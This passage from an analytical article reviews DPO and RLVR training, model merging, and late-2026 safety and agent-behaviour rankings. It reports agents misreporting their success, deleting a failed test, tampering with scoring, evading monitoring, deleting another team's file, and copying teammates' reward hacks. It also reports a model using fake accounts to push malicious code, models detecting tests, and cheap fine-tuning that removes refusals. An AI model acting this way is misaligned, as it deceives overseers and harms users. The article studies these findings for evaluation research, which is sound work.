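In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. A later checkpoint that started at 20.5% reached up to 68.5% on real problems if the prompt still told the model to solve a math problem and show its reasoning. Without that instruction, it never rose above 23%. Neither version contained a problem to solve, so the training probably brought out a way of answering the model had already learned.

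*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate from October, considers the cause unresolved because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. It notes that the studies agree on the importance of what a model learned before reinforcement learning.

### From Mistral to Qwen

RLVR's early reputation grew much as DPO's had. Zephyr, Notus, Neural-Chat and Snorkel's model all started from Mistral 7B, and most public RLVR work started from Qwen2.5. Both base models were strong, free and small enough for a university group to train. With both methods, developers copied a working recipe within weeks and measured progress on a few public tests, some of whose questions had leaked. Either method could raise scores by strengthening a habit that suited the test, such as writing longer answers for an AI judge or writing Python for MATH-500.

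A practical difference is that RLVR has an easy control experiment, in which anyone can replace the reward with a random one and see how much of the gain remains. The equivalent for DPO would be to swap the chosen and rejected answers at random. Among the early DPO releases, Notus came closest to this test. Argilla changed half of the chosen answers, and the scores hardly moved.

The version of *Spurious Rewards* presented at ICML 2026 recommends such controls, along with tests on several model families. Without a control, a paper could credit the correct-answer reward with the full 29.1-point gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the same training with rewards assigned by coin toss gained 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers therefore added 7.7 points on that test, about a quarter of the total.

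### RLVR on other models and new problems

The controls weaken many claims about particular reward schemes, but RLVR with correct rewards has held up better. It improved OLMo where most bad rewards did not, and it improved Qwen on newly generated arithmetic. The result still depends heavily on the starting model. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo checkpoints that both scored 3.5% on their problems. With the same correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5%, while the best run from the other reached 55%. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct also improved with correct rewards on the new arithmetic, but it never beat the best of 16 attempts it made before this training.

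Shao and colleagues suggest that RLVR at this scale mostly brings out abilities the base model already has. Lambert agrees, but warns against applying that conclusion to the largest laboratories, which use far more computation for reinforcement learning. OpenAI said it used ten times as much computation to train its reasoning model o3 as for its predecessor, o1. Lambert guessed that post-training took 1% to 3% of o1's total computation and 10% to 30% of o3's. He expects training on that scale to teach models new behaviors, as reinforcement learning did for programs that play Go and chess. Experiments of a few hundred steps on a 7-billion-parameter model are too small to rule that out.

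## Safety as the rankings measured it, then and now

In the releases that made DPO popular, "aligned" meant that a model does what its user wants. Many people also expect an aligned model to refuse to help with a crime and to be honest when nobody is checking. MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and the Open LLM Leaderboard did not test for either. Visitors to Chatbot Arena could vote for refusals but probably did not reward them much, since DPO on Arena votes made safety scores collapse in experiments by Ivison and colleagues.

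### Zephyr's answers to harmful requests

Tunstall and colleagues said they had left the problems of harmful outputs and illegal advice to future work. They expected safety data to be harder to make with their approach, which relied on the outputs of publicly available models.

In examples from the Zephyr paper's appendix, DPO made the model more polite but did not make it refuse a harmful request. When the team asked for a scam text message, the SFT model wrote that the recipient had won $50,000 and should reply with their bank account information. The DPO model also wrote a scam message, which promised a new iPhone, asked for personal and bank details, and urged the reader to hurry. It added a disclaimer that the message was fake and for educational purposes, but a scammer could delete that. When the team asked to be roasted, the SFT model insulted them, while the DPO model offered "constructive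 criticism".

Two samples are only anecdotes, but they are what one would expect from DPO's loss. DPO teaches a model to prefer one kind of answer over another, so it teaches refusals only if enough pairs mark a refusal as the better answer. Tunstall and colleagues thought adding prompts designed to provoke harmful answers would probably have made Zephyr safer. Xu and colleagues' later experiments with safety-labeled data support this.

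Zephyr's best-known result was scoring higher than Llama2-Chat-70B on MT-Bench. Meta had worked hard to make Llama2-Chat-70B refuse harmful requests, but MT-Bench didn't measure that, so the result showed only that Zephyr did better on helpfulness.

### What fine-tuning does to refusals

A community fine-tune can also lose refusals that the original developer trained into the model. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's public service for less than $0.20, and the model then followed nearly any harmful instruction.

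They also found that ordinary training data weakened refusals, though less severely. This finding matters more for hobbyists, who mostly had no bad intentions. When the group fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on Alpaca's training examples, its share of harmful answers rose from under 1% to about 16%.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) proposed an explanation. It found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A safe model has learned to open with something like "I cannot", and a refusal follows from there. If the answer starts any other way, the model tends to continue much as it would have without safety training. Fine-tuning on helpful answers, which rarely open with "I cannot", can easily undo such a shallow change.

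Developers built many of the fine-tunes on the Open LLM Leaderboard from base models such as Mistral 7B, which had no refusal training. Whether those fine-tunes refused anything depended on their instruction and preference data. Readers couldn't tell from the leaderboard, since a model that helped with every request and one that refused sensibly could have the same average score.

### What merging does to refusals

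Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) tested popular merging methods in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* and found that a merged model inherits its parents' unsafe behavior as well as their skills.

A rough calculation shows why one unsafe parent can be enough to make a merged model unsafe. Suppose safety training has raised a model's chance of refusing a harmful request from 5% to 95%. In log-odds, which a sigmoid converts to probabilities, the chance has risen from about −3 to +3. An equal merge with a sibling that never had this training keeps half of the parameter change. If the log-odds move in proportion, they end up at 0, and the merged model refuses only half the time. Real networks are not this regular, but the example shows how losing half of the parameter change from safety training can make a model much less safe.

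Hammoud and colleagues also proposed a remedy. Some merging methods use example data to decide how much weight to give each parent model, and the group added synthetic harmful requests with safe answers to those data. These methods then preserved refusals in the same way they preserved skill at mathematics.

People who merged models for the leaderboard had no reason to do this, and a merge that no longer refused the requests its parent models refused was just as likely to be picked for the next round.

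### Safetywashing

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues asked whether safety tests such as TruthfulQA measure anything beyond general ability. The title is their term for presenting an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety.

They began by giving every model a single capability score, based on its results on many standard tests of knowledge and reasoning:

$$c_m = \sum_k w_k\, z_{mk}$$

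Here z_mk is model m's result on test k, rescaled so that every test has the same average and spread. The weights w_k come from principal component analysis, which chooses them so that the weighted sum captures as much of the difference between models as possible. The group then calculated how closely the models' ranking on a safety test matched their ranking by capability score.

The correlation for TruthfulQA was about 0.8, but *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) points out that the study found a negative correlation for MACHIAVELLI, which tests for power-seeking and unethical behavior in text-based games.

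With a correlation of 0.8, a model that is one standard deviation above average in general ability can be expected to score about 0.8 standard deviations above average on TruthfulQA. A developer who applies DPO to an unusually strong base model will therefore probably report a good TruthfulQA score even if DPO did nothing.

Users benefit from a more truthful model whatever made it truthful, so the test can still help someone choosing a model. But because of the correlation, a high score gives little reason to credit the alignment method.

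Comparing a model before and after DPO removes most of this problem, because both versions have the same base. For example, Ivison and colleagues got a TruthfulQA gain from StackExchange answers, while scores for factual knowledge hardly moved. General ability therefore can't explain the gain, though a change in answer style could.

A low correlation with ability doesn't guarantee that a test measures safety either. Scoring models by coin toss would produce a correlation of zero without measuring safety.

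### Rankings of refusals in 2026

By late 2026, several organizations were ranking models on safety directly. On December 1 the testing company Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index, which measures how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless requests on the same subjects. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that without the second measure, a model that refused everything would come first. The index is a weighted average of the two rates, with more weight on refusals. If refusals counted twice as much as answers, a model that refused everything would score 67 out of 100, and one that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 95% of harmless ones would score 92.

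Four of the five tests in the index are public, so developers can train on similar questions, as they did with MMLU and GSM8K. Artificial Analysis wrote the fifth, which checks whether models still refuse when users try common tricks to get around refusals. The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right answer is a matter of judgment, and data privacy, where the right answer depends on context.

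Artificial Analysis runs closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models on its own computers without a separate safety filter. This realistically shows what a determined attacker could get from each. But a developer's service may block a request before it reaches the model, so a higher score for a closed model doesn't necessarily reflect better training.

Arena published its agent safety preview two days later. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网科技) describes it in *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026). From 180,000 real conversations, Arena picked 735 requests that a model should refuse, involving cyberattacks, scams and privacy violations. It gave each request five times to each of 15 open-weight models, which worked as agents with tools in a sandbox with no internet connection. Other models then judged whether the agent had actually helped in each run.

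On average, the agents complied in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, had the lowest rate at 3.6%, followed by Kimi K3.1 Pro at 8.4%. The gap between them is several standard errors wide, even counting only the 735 requests and not the repeats. MiniMax M3.1 Flash had the highest rate, 44.2%.

The repeated runs are informative. MiniMax's model complied at least once in five runs on 68.3% of the requests. If every run had been an independent 44.2% chance, the figure would have been

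$$1 - (1 - 0.442)^5 \approx 95\%$$

The model's refusals depend a good deal on the request and not just on luck, and about a third of the requests failed all five times. For an attacker, the 68.3% that succeeded at least once is the more relevant number, because trying again takes almost no effort.

Agents that began by using a tool complied in 26.9% of cases, compared with 2.1% for those that began by replying in words. This resembles the finding that refusals depend on the first few tokens, although an agent may also use a tool first because it was already going to comply. In 29.5% of cases, the agent refused only after taking some action.

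Under this grading, a weak model may look safer than a strong one that is equally willing to carry out a scam, because an agent that tries and fails has not really helped. Safetywashing would not lead a reader to expect this. The preview also leaves out closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which Arena plans to test next, and it has no human user who argues back after a refusal.

The security startup Gray Swan runs the most varied of these projects, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It covers 17 benchmarks and 78 models, though most models have results on only some of the benchmarks. Two of the main benchmarks measure how often a single attempt to get help with chemical or biological weapons succeeds. For chemical weapons, the rate was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. At a rate of 1.4%, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts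 would be about one half. Repeated attempts are not really independent, as Arena's results show, but a patient attacker can also change tactics.

FAR.AI, a safety research organization, measures persistence directly by estimating how much an attacker would have to spend. It tested only four models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that two of them, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could each be broken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

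### Rankings of how agents behave

People want an agent to refuse to help criminals. They also want it to report honestly on its own work and stay within its permissions, even when the task is harmless.

Arena's Alignment Index, from October 2026, scores 27 models on three behaviors across about 90,000 agent sessions. Its large sample is a strength. If the sessions were divided evenly, each model would have about 3,300. For a behavior that occurs in 2% of sessions, each model's rate would then have a standard error of about 0.24 percentage points, so the index could detect a difference of 0.7 points between two models.

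*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 8,600 real coding agent sessions for the research lab Transluce, found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in around 2% of sessions and evading monitoring in another 2% or so. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported the tests as converted, with a green check mark. A benchmark with a few dozen tasks could easily miss behavior this rare.

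Arena has also tried to separate a model's effect from that of the software around it. Its method for ranking agents estimates how much the choice of one component, such as the main model or a subagent, improves performance. This is closer to an ablation than an ordinary ranking is. But the method treats the main model as a single component, so it can't separate the effect of the base model from the effects of the preference data or the training method.

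Gray Swan's cheating test gives agents ordinary jobs in 25 designed scenarios and measures the average share of runs in which they cheat. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program and crossing a boundary the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

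Across 20 models, the rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Differences that large are certainly real, but smaller ones are harder to judge with so few scenarios. According to Faisal, Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1% has a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact place among the better models is uncertain. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. This is a good defense against the leaks that spoiled TruthfulQA, but outsiders can't inspect the items for faults the way users of the Open LLM Leaderboard could.

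An agent that scores well alone may not score well in a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most still copied the cheat when it was labeled as rejected.

### AI judges again

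Grading behavior is harder than checking arithmetic, so rankings like these often depend on AI judges. Petrova and Burden give the most detailed account of how well these judges work. They tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering honesty, manipulation, safety, resistance to attacks, acceptance of human oversight and scheming. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each conversation from 1 to 5, and 50 people rated a sample of 50 conversations, with five raters per conversation.

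The judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with the average human scores. When the researchers sorted the scores into pass, borderline and fail, the judge and the people agreed 70% of the time. The sample deliberately included many borderline cases, so agreement on ordinary cases may be higher.

The judge and the raters agreed much less on the specific faults in each conversation than on the overall verdict. Their agreement on faults was only 0.11, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Petrova and Burden suggest that unclear definitions or the rating form may explain the low agreement. Whatever the cause, a developer can trust such a judge's overall verdict more than its explanation of what went wrong.

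Claude models took first, second and fourth place in a ranking that a Claude model had judged. Petrova and Burden checked for favoritism and found a negligible amount. The small gaps between models are a bigger problem. The top two models' pass rates differed by 0.1 points, or about one scenario. Grok 4.1 ranked eighth by pass rate but would have been eleventh by average score.

They also found that a model that did well on one kind of behavior tended to do well on the others, and propose that there is a general factor of alignment. This factor may partly reflect general ability, but it can't be only that, since Mistral Large 3 scored lower than Mistral Small 3.2, and Claude 4.5 Opus did no better than the smaller Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

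### Models that notice the test

A model can pass a safety test by recognizing the test and refusing a harmful request that it would comply with elsewhere, whereas recognizing a math test isn't enough to pass it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that models can reliably tell alignment tests from ordinary use when asked to. That doesn't prove they behave differently in tests, but it makes a good safety score harder to interpret.

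In October 2026 this became a practical disagreement. During one of the institute's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute agreed Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. They disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because of better training or because the models had realized they were in a test.

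If two organizations with this much access to the models can't settle the question, a reader of a public ranking is unlikely to. Rankings based on real sessions, such as the Alignment Index, should suffer less from this problem than rankings based on designed scenarios. A model may still take a sandbox without internet access as a clue that it is being tested.

### Sponsors and missing comparisons

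The new rankings have commercial ties too. Arena sells evaluations to companies whose models it ranks. Artificial Analysis developed its list of risks with Nvidia and Microsoft, which both make models, and its partners, including Gray Swan, helped decide which harms the index covers. Faisal writes that Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers and is working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks, but that it pays for its public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy.

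None of this shows that anyone bought a better score. Nvidia's own Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest of 24 models to break in Gray Swan's public competition in November 2026. But a partner can still influence a ranking by helping to choose what it measures.

Like the older leaderboards, all of these rankings compare finished models, so they can't show whether DPO makes a model safer than PPO or RLVR does. The missing comparison would take little work, because the Allen Institute publishes versions of its Olmo 3 models saved after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning, and Arena's preview already tests open-weight models. Running all three versions through the same 735 requests would show how refusals changed at each stage, at least for that one recipe.
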